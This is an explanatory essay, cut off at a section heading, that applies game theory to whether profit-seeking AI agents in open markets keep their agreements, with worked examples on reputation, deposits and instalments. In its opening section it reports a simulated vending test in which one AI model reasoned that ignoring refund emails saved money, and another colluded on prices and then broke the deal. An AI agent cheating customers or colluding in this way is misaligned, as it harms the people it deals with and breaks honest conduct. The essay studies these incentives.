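# Incentive-compatible cooperation in open agent markets: when profit-seeking agents keep their agreements

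## Why a profit-seeking agent might break an agreement

Incentive-compatible cooperation is cooperation that is in every party's interest, so nobody has to rely on the others' goodwill. Economists have long studied it among people and firms. It now matters in practice for software too, because programs with different owners have begun to trade with each other, and an owner will usually want its program to get the best terms it can.

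In this literature, an agent is anything that has preferences and acts on them. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* covers people, bees, firms and countries, and it also fits a program that negotiates for its owner. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One gives up some of its user's preferences in return for payment from the other. They expect a large economy of such dealings to form by default, without planning, and to mix freely with the human one.

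In an open market, agents with different owners can enter and leave freely, often under names they choose themselves. The idea goes back to *Markets and Computation*, an early proposal for trade between programs, in which software already "serves different owners pursuing different goals". In today's agent markets, as *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes them, participants may lack a shared identity provider, reputation system or way of settling payments.

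Some of the infrastructure for open agent markets exists, and *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) lists three pieces of it. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets a program pay for data or computing over ordinary web requests, using digital tokens pegged to a currency. ERC-8004, a proposed standard of August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, adds public registries of agents' identities and reputations. ERC-8183, from February 2026, adds escrow, in which the client pays into a holding account and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client.

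### One trade with a stranger

Suppose a buyer agent needs a data set cleaned, and a seller agent offers to do the work for 10, paid in advance. The result is worth 15 to the buyer, and the work costs the seller 6. If both keep the agreement, the buyer gains 5 and the seller gains 4, so the trade creates a surplus of 9. But once paid, the seller could keep the money and do nothing. It would then gain 10 instead of 4, and the buyer would lose 10. Breaking an agreement for gain in this way is cheating, and the extra 6 the seller gains is the temptation.

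Suppose that the two will never meet again, that no other buyer will hear what happened, and that no court or platform will step in. A seller interested only in money keeps the 10. A buyer that can work this out does not pay, and both end up with nothing. The loss caused by untrustworthy sellers is a trade worth 9 that did not take place, and it would not appear in a count of frauds because nobody was cheated.

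The buyer is reasoning by backward induction, which means predicting what the agent with the last move will do and choosing the earlier move accordingly. A promise from the seller doesn't change the buyer's reasoning, because a seller that intends to cheat would make the same promise. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk. In Hobbes's version of the problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, two people agree to help build each other's houses. Once the first house is built, its owner can get the other person's labour for free by breaking the agreement.

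A buyer will pay if it thinks the seller is likely enough to deliver. Let *p* be the buyer's estimate of the probability that the seller will deliver. Paying then brings a gain of 5 with probability *p* and a loss of 10 with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected gain of 15*p* − 10. This is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. So a buyer that cannot tell sellers apart, and believes that only half of them are honest, will buy from none of them, and the honest sellers lose trade too.

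Some current AI agents reason like the seller in this example, at least some of the time. The AI safety testing company Andon Labs lets AI models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in total across six runs, and that in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 in the same test. This is one simulation, and the reasoning comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of how common such conduct is. Still, the difference between the two models suggests that the lack of a clear penalty did not determine their behaviour by itself. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites a series of studies in which market agents built on language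 models behave worse when honesty conflicts with payoff.

### Utility and profit

The average that the buyer worked out is a simple case of expected utility. A utility function attaches a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

$$EU = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

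An expected-utility maximiser always picks the option for which this sum is highest. In the buyer's calculation, utility was simply money gained or lost.

An agent's utility need not be money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over gambles fit the expected utility formula, for some utility function, if and only if they meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). For any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). If two gambles share a component, that component makes no difference to which gamble the agent prefers (independence).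 These conditions restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, but not what the agent may care about.

Suppose the seller cares about the buyer, so that its utility is its own gain plus a fraction *w* of the buyer's gain. Delivering is then worth 4 + 5*w* and cheating is worth 10 − 10*w*, so the seller does better by delivering when *w* is above 0.4. A seller that gives no weight to the buyer's gain will also deliver if it would give up more than 6 to avoid breaking its word. Both sellers maximise expected utility and still keep their agreement in a single trade with a stranger, with nobody watching.

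The trouble therefore comes from a narrower kind of agent, the payoff-maximiser, which is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is only its own material gain. A rational agent need not be a cheat, though people often conclude that it must be because they confuse expected-utility maximisers with payoff-maximisers.

Unselfish agents can also have this problem. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example with two saints, one of whom wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other those of Bogotá. An aid agency asks each to nominate a city. It gives the most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and the least if each names her own. Whatever the other saint does, each gets more food to her own children by naming her own city, so both do, and the agency gives the smallest sum. This happens because the saints want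 different things, even though neither wants anything for herself. Agents that work faithfully for different owners could easily be in the same position.

### When both sides can cheat

In the prepaid trade only the seller has a chance to cheat. Often both sides do. Suppose that two agents agree to swap data files, and each must send its file before it can check what the other has sent. Each starts with 1. Preparing a genuine file costs 1, and receiving one is worth 2. The payoffs, with agent A's first, are then:

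| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is called defection. If B keeps the agreement, A gets 3 by cheating and 2 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping the agreement. A gets 1 more by cheating whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So two payoff-maximisers end up with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by keeping the agreement.

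Mutual cheating is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a payoff-maximiser would not carry out. Suppose that in the prepaid trade a cheated buyer could spend 1 to do the seller 8 worth of damage. If the buyer pays and plans to retaliate if cheated, the seller gets 4 by delivering and 10 − 8 = 2 by cheating. Neither side gains by changing its strategy, so the buyer's plan and the seller's delivery form a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is empty, because a payoff-maximising buyer that had been cheated would not spend 1 to get nothing back. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that play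 never does reach. Any account of punishment among payoff-maximisers has to pass this stricter test, because carrying out a punishment usually costs the punisher something.

Most sellers hope to trade more than once, and then the future enters the calculation. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next period's payoff. It covers both impatience and the chance that trade stops: a seller that weighs next period's money at 0.95, and sees a 10 per cent chance that there will be no next period, has a δ of about 0.86. An honest seller that expects to earn 4 in every later period values that prospect today at

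$$4\delta + 4\delta^2 + 4\delta^3 + \dots = \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}$$

This sum is the continuation value. It is 36 at δ = 0.9 but only 4 at δ = 0.5, while the temptation is 6 in both cases. So the seller's patience matters a great deal, as does whether it would really lose that later trade by cheating.

### What openness changes

Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) surveyed this problem in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, when the systems being considered were peer-to-peer networks and early web services. Their explanation of why open systems are hard still holds up well. The agents represent different stakeholders, so each is most plausibly designed to maximise its own utility. Agents can also leave at any time, so one could sell poor goods, leave once it is paid and return under a new identity without being punished. Partners differ in speed, quality and policy, which makes it hard to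 know what to expect from any one of them. Designers can also choose from many protocols, which have different rules and produce different results.

A conventional trading platform reduces several of these problems by asking for business credentials or a verified means of payment, keeping the transaction history and shutting out offenders. Gatta and colleagues point out that an agent whose identity cannot be traced to an accountable person or company may face little penalty beyond a damaged record, which may not last long.

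Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or will return a favour, even though it could gain by defecting. The buyer's *p* is a belief of this kind. An agent can form it from its own dealings with a partner, from what others report, or from what it knows of the partner's motives and abilities. Ramchurn and colleagues call this individual-level trust and distinguish it from system-level trust, where the market's rules force participants to be trustworthy, so that a buyer can deal safely with a seller it knows nothing about.

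Rules that achieve this are incentive-compatible, meaning that each agent profits most by following them. The standard example is the Vickrey auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 15. Bidding 18 instead of 15 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 15 and 18, in which case the bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth to it. Bidding 12 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 12 and 15, in which case the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Its best bid is therefore its true value, whatever the others do. The auctioneer, however, can profit by cheating. Because only it sees all the bids, it can invent a second-highest bid just below the winning one and keep the extra payment. The bidders can also collude. A claim that rules are incentive-compatible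 should therefore specify for which agents, and for which of their choices.

*Markets and Computation* notes that a computer system can impose rules as real constraints, whereas a legal system can only penalise those who break them. A program without access to a file cannot read it, however much it would gain. Such constraints prevent theft and tampering better than they prevent bad service, because it is much harder to write one that ensures an agent always returns a data set properly cleaned.

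According to the survey, beliefs and rules make up for each other's weaknesses. Agents have to judge their partners when rules cannot guarantee good conduct, or can do so only by reducing efficiency. When agents have too little information to judge by, rules can limit what their partners are able to do. However, if the rules make lying impossible or unprofitable, an agent's clean record under them is weak evidence of what it would do without them. Ramchurn and colleagues make this point about lying, and it seems to hold for delivery too, because a seller that has always delivered under strict enforcement may be honest or may never have had anything to gain by cheating.

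### The gap, and four ways to close it

Some agreements need no protection. If two agents agree on a file format, neither gains by switching to another, so the agreement holds by itself. An agreement is harder to sustain when it would benefit all the parties but at least one of them would profit more by breaking it. We call these cases the gap. The prepaid trade and the file swap both fall into it when they happen only once. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats the same difficulty as a problem of commitment, in which agents miss joint gains because they cannot credibly bind themselves against the incentive to go back on a deal. "All the parties" means only those who make the agreement, not everyone it affects. In Andon Labs' vending test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI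 models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This broke the agreement, but customers benefited from the lower price.

There are four main positions on what can close the gap. The first relies on repeated trade. A seller that expects enough later business will not risk it for a gain of 6 from cheating, provided that the seller is patient, that it would lose that business by cheating, and that later buyers find out what it did. The second relies on contracts, escrow and deposits (money that an agent puts up in advance and loses if it is found to have cheated). It needs someone who can establish whether the work was done and whose ruling takes effect. The third is that agents can trust each other if they inspect each other's decision rules before they deal. This requires that the rules be readable and that the program shown be the one that runs. The fourth is that agents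 must value honesty for its own sake, which amounts to replacing the payoff-maximiser with a different agent. It depends on whether developers can build such an agent and whether its partners can recognise it. The positions differ on what agents maximise, whether a cheat can escape its past, how much outsiders can observe, and whether anyone will enforce the terms.

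## First position: repeated trade makes honesty the profitable choice

The first position is that the prospect of later trade is often enough to keep a payoff-maximiser honest, even without legal enforcement or moral scruples. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) expresses this idea as a stopping rule. Each party ends the relationship if and only if its immediate gain from doing so exceeds the expected present value of continuing. No third party enforces the agreement, rules on violations or sets damages. The agreement is self-enforcing if stopping is never the better choice for any party.

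There is some evidence that firms keep agreements to protect future trade. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, cite Stewart Macaulay's 1963 finding that firms very rarely relied on formal contracts or the threat of legal action against each other. They call his evidence that firms were instead held to their agreements by the fear of losing future business "sketchy".

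### How patient the seller must be

Take the data-cleaning trade again, and let it recur every period. The buyer follows a simple rule: it pays as long as the seller has always delivered, and never pays again after the first failure. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. A seller that always delivers earns 4 in every period, which is worth 4/(1 − δ) when we include the present one. A seller that cheats keeps 10 once and earns nothing afterwards. Delivering is at least as good if

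$$\frac{4}{1-\delta} \ge 10, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \ge 0.6$$

Every period looks the same to the seller, so if cheating does not pay today it will not pay later either.

The buyer's threat is also credible, unlike the earlier threat to spend 1 to damage the seller. Once the seller has cheated, it has no later trade to protect and would cheat again if it got the chance. The buyer therefore loses nothing by refusing to pay, and the two strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

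For software that trades every few minutes, interest between trades is negligible, so δ is almost entirely the chance that there will be a next trade. If that chance is 0.6 each time, the seller will make 1.5 further trades on average, which would earn it 6, exactly the size of the temptation. An agent whose owner may switch it off tomorrow can therefore fall short of the threshold however patient it is.

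The same reasoning gives a threshold for any agreement of this kind. Let *T* be the payoff from cheating a partner that keeps the agreement, *R* the payoff when both keep it, and *P* the payoff in each period after the agreement has collapsed. Then keeping the agreement is worthwhile if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

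The numerator is the extra gain from breaking the agreement once instead of keeping it. The threshold is (10 − 4)/(10 − 0) = 0.6 for the seller, as before, and (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5 for the file swap.

Grim trigger is harsh because one failure ends the relationship for good. Robert Axelrod made the case for a milder rule in 1984, after running computer tournaments in which people entered programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, which keeps the agreement in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. In the file swap, an agent facing tit for tat does best to keep the agreement whenever δ is at least 0.5.

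However, a patient payoff-maximiser would not always carry out tit for tat's punishment. If one agent cheats and both then follow tit for tat, they take turns cheating, and the agent that retaliates first gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. If it ignored the offence, it would get 2 every round, which is worth more whenever δ is above 0.5. Tit for tat therefore fails the stricter test of subgame perfection among patient payoff-maximisers, although it did well against the programs that people submitted.

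### The folk theorem

The seller example is one case of a general result in game theory, the folk theorem. Roughly, if players repeat a game without a known end and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than if cooperation broke down.

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) is the standard reference for a version of this argument with credible punishments. It shows that if the players are patient enough, any pattern of play that gives every player more, on average, than some Nash equilibrium of the single game is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game.

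The proof uses trigger strategies. The players follow the chosen pattern as long as everyone has done so, and after the first departure they play the single-game equilibrium forever. A player that departs gains at most a fixed amount *G* once, then loses at least *L* in every later period, because the pattern was better for it than the equilibrium. These losses are worth at least δ*L*/(1 − δ) today, which grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so they exceed *G* when δ is high enough. In the seller example, *G* is 6 and *L* is 4. The players will carry out the punishment because it is an equilibrium of the single game, so none of them can gain by abandoning it alone.

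Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to harsher punishments. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it plays its best response. They proved that sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided there are only two players or a "full dimensionality" condition holds.

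The proof is difficult because holding a player to the minmax payoff can hurt the punishers. Two players can solve this by punishing each other for a limited time and restarting the punishment if either stops early. With three or more, the players reward those who carried out the punishment, and full dimensionality guarantees that they can do so without rewarding the offender. In the file swap, an agent can always secure 1 by cheating, which is also its payoff in the single-game equilibrium, so the extension adds nothing there.

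These theorems assume that the same players meet repeatedly, but in an open market a buyer may deal with a given seller only once. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, studied what happens when one player stays and its partners change. A partner that is about to leave cares only about the present round, so it chooses whatever is best for it in that round, given what it expects the player that stays to do.

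In the prepaid trade, a buyer that will never return still wants to pay if it expects delivery, and the seller still wants to deliver if later buyers will know what it did. In the file swap, however, a partner that will never return gains by cheating whatever it expects the other agent to do. The lasting agent knows this and cheats too, however patient it is. So when a lasting agent deals with agents that won't return, it helps to arrange the trade so that only the lasting agent can cheat.

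The seller may not last long either. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, showed that reputation can belong to a name rather than to its current user. In his model, a seller operates for one period, buying an established name at the start and selling it at the end. The name becomes worthless if the seller abuses a buyer's trust. In our example, a seller that delivers earns 4 and gets back what it paid for the name, while a seller that cheats earns 10 and loses what it paid, so it will deliver if the name cost more than 6. An owner could therefore replace its seller agent with a new model every month and still have reason to keep each one honest, as long as the business kept a name it could sell or keep using.

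### When the end is known

If the seller announces that it will close after ten trades, the tenth is no different from a single trade with a stranger, and the buyer will not pay. Nothing the seller does in the ninth trade can then affect the tenth, so it will cheat in the ninth as well. The same argument applies to the eighth and every trade before it, so the buyer never pays. Klein and Leffler found that this happens at any price, because however much buyers pay for quality in the last period, the seller does better by taking the money and delivering the worst quality it can.

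A fixed closing date prevents trade because buyers know it. A seller that is certain to make exactly ten trades cannot get a single buyer to pay. A seller with a 10 per cent chance of closing after each trade also makes ten trades on average, but its δ is 0.9 (ignoring interest), well above the threshold of 0.6. Some buyers will meet this second seller on its last day, but it has a reason to deliver as long as neither side knows which day that is. An owner that publishes its agent's retirement date may therefore harm the agent's trade more than one that keeps the date open.

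David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson described another solution in 1982, which relies on a small doubt about what kind of agent the partner is. Suppose ten buyers come to the seller in turn, and each knows the seller's record and thinks it might be an agent that always delivers on principle. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the seller values future money as much as present money.

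The last buyer will pay only if it thinks the chance of delivery is at least two thirds. Only a principled seller would deliver in the last trade, so the buyer must be at least two-thirds sure that the seller is principled. The ninth buyer can be less sure, because even a selfish seller has a reason to deliver when a clean record could earn it a final payment of 10. In equilibrium, the selfish seller delivers just often enough that a delivery raises the tenth buyer's belief that the seller is principled to two thirds. This makes the total chance of delivery one and a half times the ninth buyer's initial belief, so that belief needs to be only 4/9. Each earlier trade multiplies the required belief by two thirds. The first of the ten buyers will therefore pay if it thinks there is at least a (2/3)¹⁰ chance, or about 1.7 per cent, that the seller is principled.

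If the buyers start out believing there is a 10 per cent chance that the seller is inherently honest, a selfish seller always delivers in the first four trades, then cheats with rising probability from the fifth onwards. A few inherently honest agents can thus make selfish agents behave honestly in most of their trades. Fudenberg and Maskin showed more generally that in a long but finite game, slight doubt about the players' payoffs can produce an outcome close to any that is possible in the endless game.

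### Why an honest seller needs a margin

So far the seller has earned 4 on each trade. In a competitive market, rivals would undercut it until little of that was left. Klein and Leffler found that every firm cheats at the fully competitive price, even when conditions are otherwise almost as favourable to honesty as possible. In their model, buyers tell each other about bad quality at no cost, so a firm that cheats once loses all its future customers, and it cannot return under a new name. They also assumed that managers place no value on honesty in itself.

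If competition eliminates the seller's profit margin, the seller no longer has a reason to be honest. In the example, if competition pushes the price down to 6, the seller earns nothing by delivering, now or later, so it has no future profit to lose by cheating.

Let *m* be the margin, so that the price is 6 + *m*. A seller that delivers earns *m* in every period, and a seller that cheats earns 6 + *m* once. Honesty pays if

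$$\frac{m}{1-\delta} \ge 6 + m, \quad \text{which means} \quad m \ge \frac{6(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

Shapiro derived the general rule in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper published in 1983 under a slightly different title. Under this rule, the premium over cost must equal the interest rate per period times what the seller saves by cutting quality. Here the seller saves 6, and the interest rate that corresponds to a discount factor δ is (1 − δ)/δ.

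| Discount factor | Smallest margin that keeps the seller honest | Lowest price a buyer can trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 6.06 |

The buyer values the work at 15, so below a δ of 0.4 no price suits both sides and the trade cannot happen on reputation alone. The premium is small when sellers are patient. Klein and Leffler call this premium "protection money" that buyers pay for good performance, and they trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because their customers had to trust them with precious metals.

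A buyer that understands this will refuse an offer that is too cheap. At δ = 0.9, a seller asking 6.30 will cheat, so the buyer should refuse even though that price could cover an honest seller's costs. An agent that buys from the lowest bidder would pick the seller with the least reason to deliver. To set a minimum price, the buyer has to know roughly what the work costs and how patient sellers are.

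A permanent profit ought to attract new sellers until it disappears. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete it away by spending on things that lose their value if the firm cheats, such as an expensive sign or a logo. This spending works like collateral. It can also inform buyers who are unsure of a firm's costs, since a firm that has spent heavily on its name must expect a margin large enough to recover the money.

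In Shapiro's model newcomers pay for their reputation in a different way. Buyers have no reason to trust them yet, so they must sell good work at the price of the worst work. In our example the worst work is no work, so a newcomer does its first job for nothing and loses 6. At δ = 0.9 its later margins of 0.67 are worth exactly 6 at the time of that first job, so over its lifetime it makes no profit beyond a normal return. A seller that cheats and starts again under another name has to take the initial loss again, which discourages cheating, though how well this works in practice is a separate question.

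Shapiro's formula also covers slow or unreliable information. If buyers discover bad work only half the time, the required premium doubles. A minimum standard lowers the premium. If the marketplace could guarantee that every seller does at least half the work, cheating would save 3 instead of 6 and the premium would halve.

Software may make one of this theory's conditions harder to meet. A seller that plans to cheat will take as many orders as it can before the news spreads, and Klein and Leffler show that a sufficient premium exists only if this expansion has a limit. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, they require that a cheating firm increase its output no more than 20 times. They thought this condition easy to meet, since factories cannot expand that fast. But an agent that takes payment and delivers nothing does not need to expand production. In our example with δ = 0.9, a seller that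 can collect four payments at once instead of its usual one needs a margin of 4 to stay honest. If it can collect ten, no margin is enough, because a higher price raises the reward for cheating at least as fast as the reward for honesty. Reputation would then work only if something limited how many prepaid orders an agent could hold at a time.

### Patience as a measure of trustworthiness

If honesty depends on the discount factor, a buyer would want to know the seller's discount factor. Hazard and Singh's *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce* defines trustworthiness as a single number, stable over time, that ranks agents by how large a loss they would accept to fulfil a commitment. It proves that any such number is equivalent to a discount factor, assuming that agents are rational, that their utilities add up across events and that one agent's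 utility can be compared with another's.

The central step of the proof uses stability, which requires that an agent indifferent between two commitments today remain indifferent if both are postponed by a month. When utilities are additive, this holds only if each unit of delay multiplies every payoff by the same factor, the discount factor. Since trustworthiness is a single number, it must be the discount factor.

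Buyers would infer a seller's discount factor from its conduct. In one of Hazard and Singh's examples, a seller charges $5 for an item that costs it $4 to make well and $1 to make badly, and a disappointed buyer would warn three regular customers. The seller would be indifferent between good and bad quality at a discount factor of 0.5, so a good item shows that its discount factor is at least 0.5, and a bad item shows that it is at most 0.5. Buyers can combine such bounds. If one comment puts a seller above 1/2 and another puts it below 7/8, a third buyer with no other information would estimate 11/16. Hazard and Singh then apply this estimate to a $10 item and predict that the seller will cheat, but their inequality implies that it will deliver. Buyers can also learn about a seller's discount factor before any trade, because an impatient seller lowers its asking price faster when nobody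 buys.

For a seller with no record, Hazard and Singh suggest treating every discount factor between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In the data-cleaning trade, the threshold is 0.6 if only one buyer would leave, so a stranger has a 40 per cent chance of being patient enough. The buyer needs a chance of two thirds, so it should not pay. If four regular buyers would leave, the seller stands to lose 16 per period instead of 4, and the threshold falls to about 0.27. The chance that the stranger is patient enough rises to 73 per cent, so the buyer should pay.

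Unlike a star rating, this measure can carry over from one product to another. A seller that has delivered a hundred cheap items has shown only that it would not cheat for a small gain. But a buyer that knows the seller's likely costs can work out whether a seller that patient would still deliver a large order.

But the measure predicts honesty only where cheating has consequences. Hazard and Singh acknowledge that an agent with a high discount factor may steal if it expects to escape notice, and that if the agent is right about when others are watching, no objective trust system could distinguish it from an honest one. An agent's discount factor can also change suddenly. A business close to bankruptcy becomes impatient, and so does an agent whose owner has decided to leave the market. It is probably best to treat a measured discount factor as a summary of how an agent has responded to its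 incentives so far, and to check whether those incentives still apply.

### Equilibria that nobody would want

The folk theorem covers far more than honest trade. If every buyer expects to be cheated, none pays, and no seller has a reputation worth protecting. This is also an equilibrium, at any level of patience. Rasmusen (1992) summarises the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, and some are very lopsided. In the file swap, two patient agents could settle into a pattern in which A cheats every third round and B puts up with it. B would average 4/3 per round, still more than the 1 it would get if they stopped cooperating.

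This is a serious objection to the theorem as a prediction, because the theorem shows only that patient payoff-maximisers can trade honestly, not that they will. The same objection applies to Kreps's model, where a name is valuable only because later sellers expect buyers to trust it. If sellers stop expecting this, the name becomes worthless, even if nothing else about the market has changed.

Defenders reply that agents rarely have to choose among equilibria without help. A marketplace can publish the rule it expects everyone to follow, and owners can build their agents to start from it. If buyers and sellers both expect the rule to hold, neither gains by being the only one to break it, so the rule needs no enforcement beyond their own responses. Kreps gives corporate culture a similar role: people inside and outside a firm can use it to predict how the firm will behave, including in situations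 that no one foresaw when making agreements. He also admits that economists lacked the tools to deal properly with the unforeseen. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means repetition works together with some shared expectation, which has to come from elsewhere.

Price-fixing is harder to answer because the parties to the agreement get what they want. Suppose two sellers compete for work that costs them 6 and is worth 15 to buyers, who can check quality before they pay. If the sellers agree to charge 15 and split the work evenly, each earns 4.5 per period. A seller that slightly undercuts the other takes all the work and earns almost 9, but a price war then leaves both with nothing. The patience threshold for sustaining the cartel is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 0) = 0.5, which is lower than the 0.6 that the honest seller needed, so sellers patient enough to deal honestly with buyers can also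 sustain a cartel against them.

Free entry offers some protection against collusion. With *n* sellers the threshold rises to 1 − 1/*n*, so ten sellers need a δ of at least 0.9 to keep colluding, and a newcomer outside the agreement can undercut them all. Telser also applied his theory to groups of sellers to find when competition is more profitable for them than collusion. However, agents that trade every few minutes may have a δ very close to 1, in which case even a large cartel could hold. More patience would not prevent this, so buyers need competition rules or new entrants.

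### Whether the punishment would happen

Another objection is that the agents can renegotiate after one of them cheats. Under grim trigger, two agents that swap files would then get 1 each per round forever, though they could get 2 each by cooperating. The cheat can propose that they start again, and its victim would gain by agreeing. If the cheat can foresee this, the threat of punishment no longer deters it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that punishments that hurt the punisher are implausible for this reason, even when they are subgame-perfect. They show that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain.

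Agents can avoid this problem by choosing a punishment that the victim prefers to forgiveness. In the file swap, suppose that after B cheats, B must send a genuine file in the next round while A sends nothing of value. A gets 3 in that round and B gets 0, and then they return to 2 each. A therefore prefers the punishment to a fresh start. B accepts the penalty if δ is at least 0.5, because refusing only postpones it. At the same value of δ, the penalty also deters B from cheating in the first place. So in this game the possibility of renegotiation doesn't require agents to be more patient, though they need a more careful rule than "never again".

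A seller that has kept a buyer's money could make amends in a similar way by doing the next job free, and would be willing to do so at a δ of 0.6 or more. Buyers who can take that job to another seller at the going price lose nothing by leaving, so they have little reason to accept less than that. A discount from the cheat should not win them back if it would leave the cheat too small a margin to stay honest.

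## Second position: contracts, escrow and deposits must cover what reputation cannot

A buyer cannot count on the prospect of later trade to keep a seller honest if the seller is about to shut down, or if competition has left it no profit to protect. Supporters of the second position therefore want to change the payoffs of each trade so that cheating costs the seller more than it gains, even if the two never trade again.

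### The deposit that makes honesty pay

Suppose that the seller in the data-cleaning trade puts up a deposit *D* before the buyer pays. It gets the deposit back if it delivers, and loses it if it cheats and someone establishes that it did. Let *q* be the detection probability, the chance that a seller that cheats loses its deposit. Delivering earns 4, as before, and cheating earns 10 minus an expected loss of *qD*. Honesty pays if

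$$4 \ge 10 - qD, \quad \text{which means} \quad D \ge \frac{6}{q}$$

A deposit of 6 is enough if all cheating is detected, and 12 if half of it is. The required deposit doesn't depend on a discount factor, so it is the same for a seller that will close tomorrow. It doesn't depend on the price either, because a higher price adds the same amount to the payoff from delivering and from cheating. Reputation works only if the seller has a profit margin to lose, but a deposit can keep a seller honest even when the price only just covers the seller's costs.

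Those costs now include the cost of tying up money. If this comes to 10 per cent of the deposit per trade, the honest seller's position is:

| Detection probability | Smallest deposit | Cost of tying it up | What the honest seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.15 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | −2 |

At a detection probability of 0.1, the deposit costs the honest seller 6, more than the 4 it earns from the trade, so it leaves the market. The buyer, for whom the work is worth 15, could keep the seller by paying at least 12 instead of 10. But the deposit would still cost 6 of the 9 that the trade creates, and below a detection probability of about 0.07 no price would suit both sides.

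Ten per cent per trade is a lot for a job that takes minutes. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, locking up 60 for a day costs less than 0.02. The cost becomes serious when a new agent has no money and cannot borrow any, or when bad work takes months to show, because the deposit has to stay locked until then. Gatta and colleagues, who include deposits in their model of reputation, suggest that a platform could reduce the cost by investing the deposit and paying the agent a return.

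Wrong verdicts are harder to deal with. If an honest seller loses its deposit with probability *f*, the smallest deposit rises to 6/(*q* − *f*). With *q* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, an honest seller must put up 15 and can expect to lose 1.5 of it. If honest sellers lose their deposits as often as cheats do, no deposit is large enough. Each prepaid order also needs its own deposit. A seller with a single deposit of 12 behind ten orders could gain 60 by cheating on all of them and lose at most 12.

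### Small instalments

The two sides can also reduce the gain from cheating instead of raising the penalty. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser studied what they called unenforced exchange, in which software agents with no enforcer divide a trade into small instalments. Suppose the seller cleans the data set in *n* equal parts. For each part, the buyer first pays 10/*n*, then the seller does the cleaning at a cost of 6/*n*. A seller that takes a payment and stops gains only the 6/*n* it would have spent cleaning that part.

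Early in the trade, a seller that stops also gives up a profit of 4/*n* on every part still to come. But nothing follows the last part, so the seller still gains by taking the last payment and not delivering, and the trade unravels from the end as it does for a seller with a known closing date. Instalments therefore work only if cheating costs the seller at least 6/*n* outside the trade. If a seller that cheats must buy a new identity for 0.5, twelve instalments are enough. If a new identity costs 0.01, the trade needs 600.

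The order of moves also matters. If the seller worked first and the buyer paid afterwards, the buyer would have the last chance to cheat and would gain 10/*n* by doing so. The agent who would gain less by cheating should move last.

Software is well suited to this kind of trade because each extra message or payment costs little. These costs still add up. If checking and paying for each part costs 0.01, doing so for 600 parts costs 6. The work must also be divisible. A half-cleaned data set can be useful, but many programs are useless until finished, and a seller that holds the missing piece can demand more money for it.

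### Contracts with breach penalties

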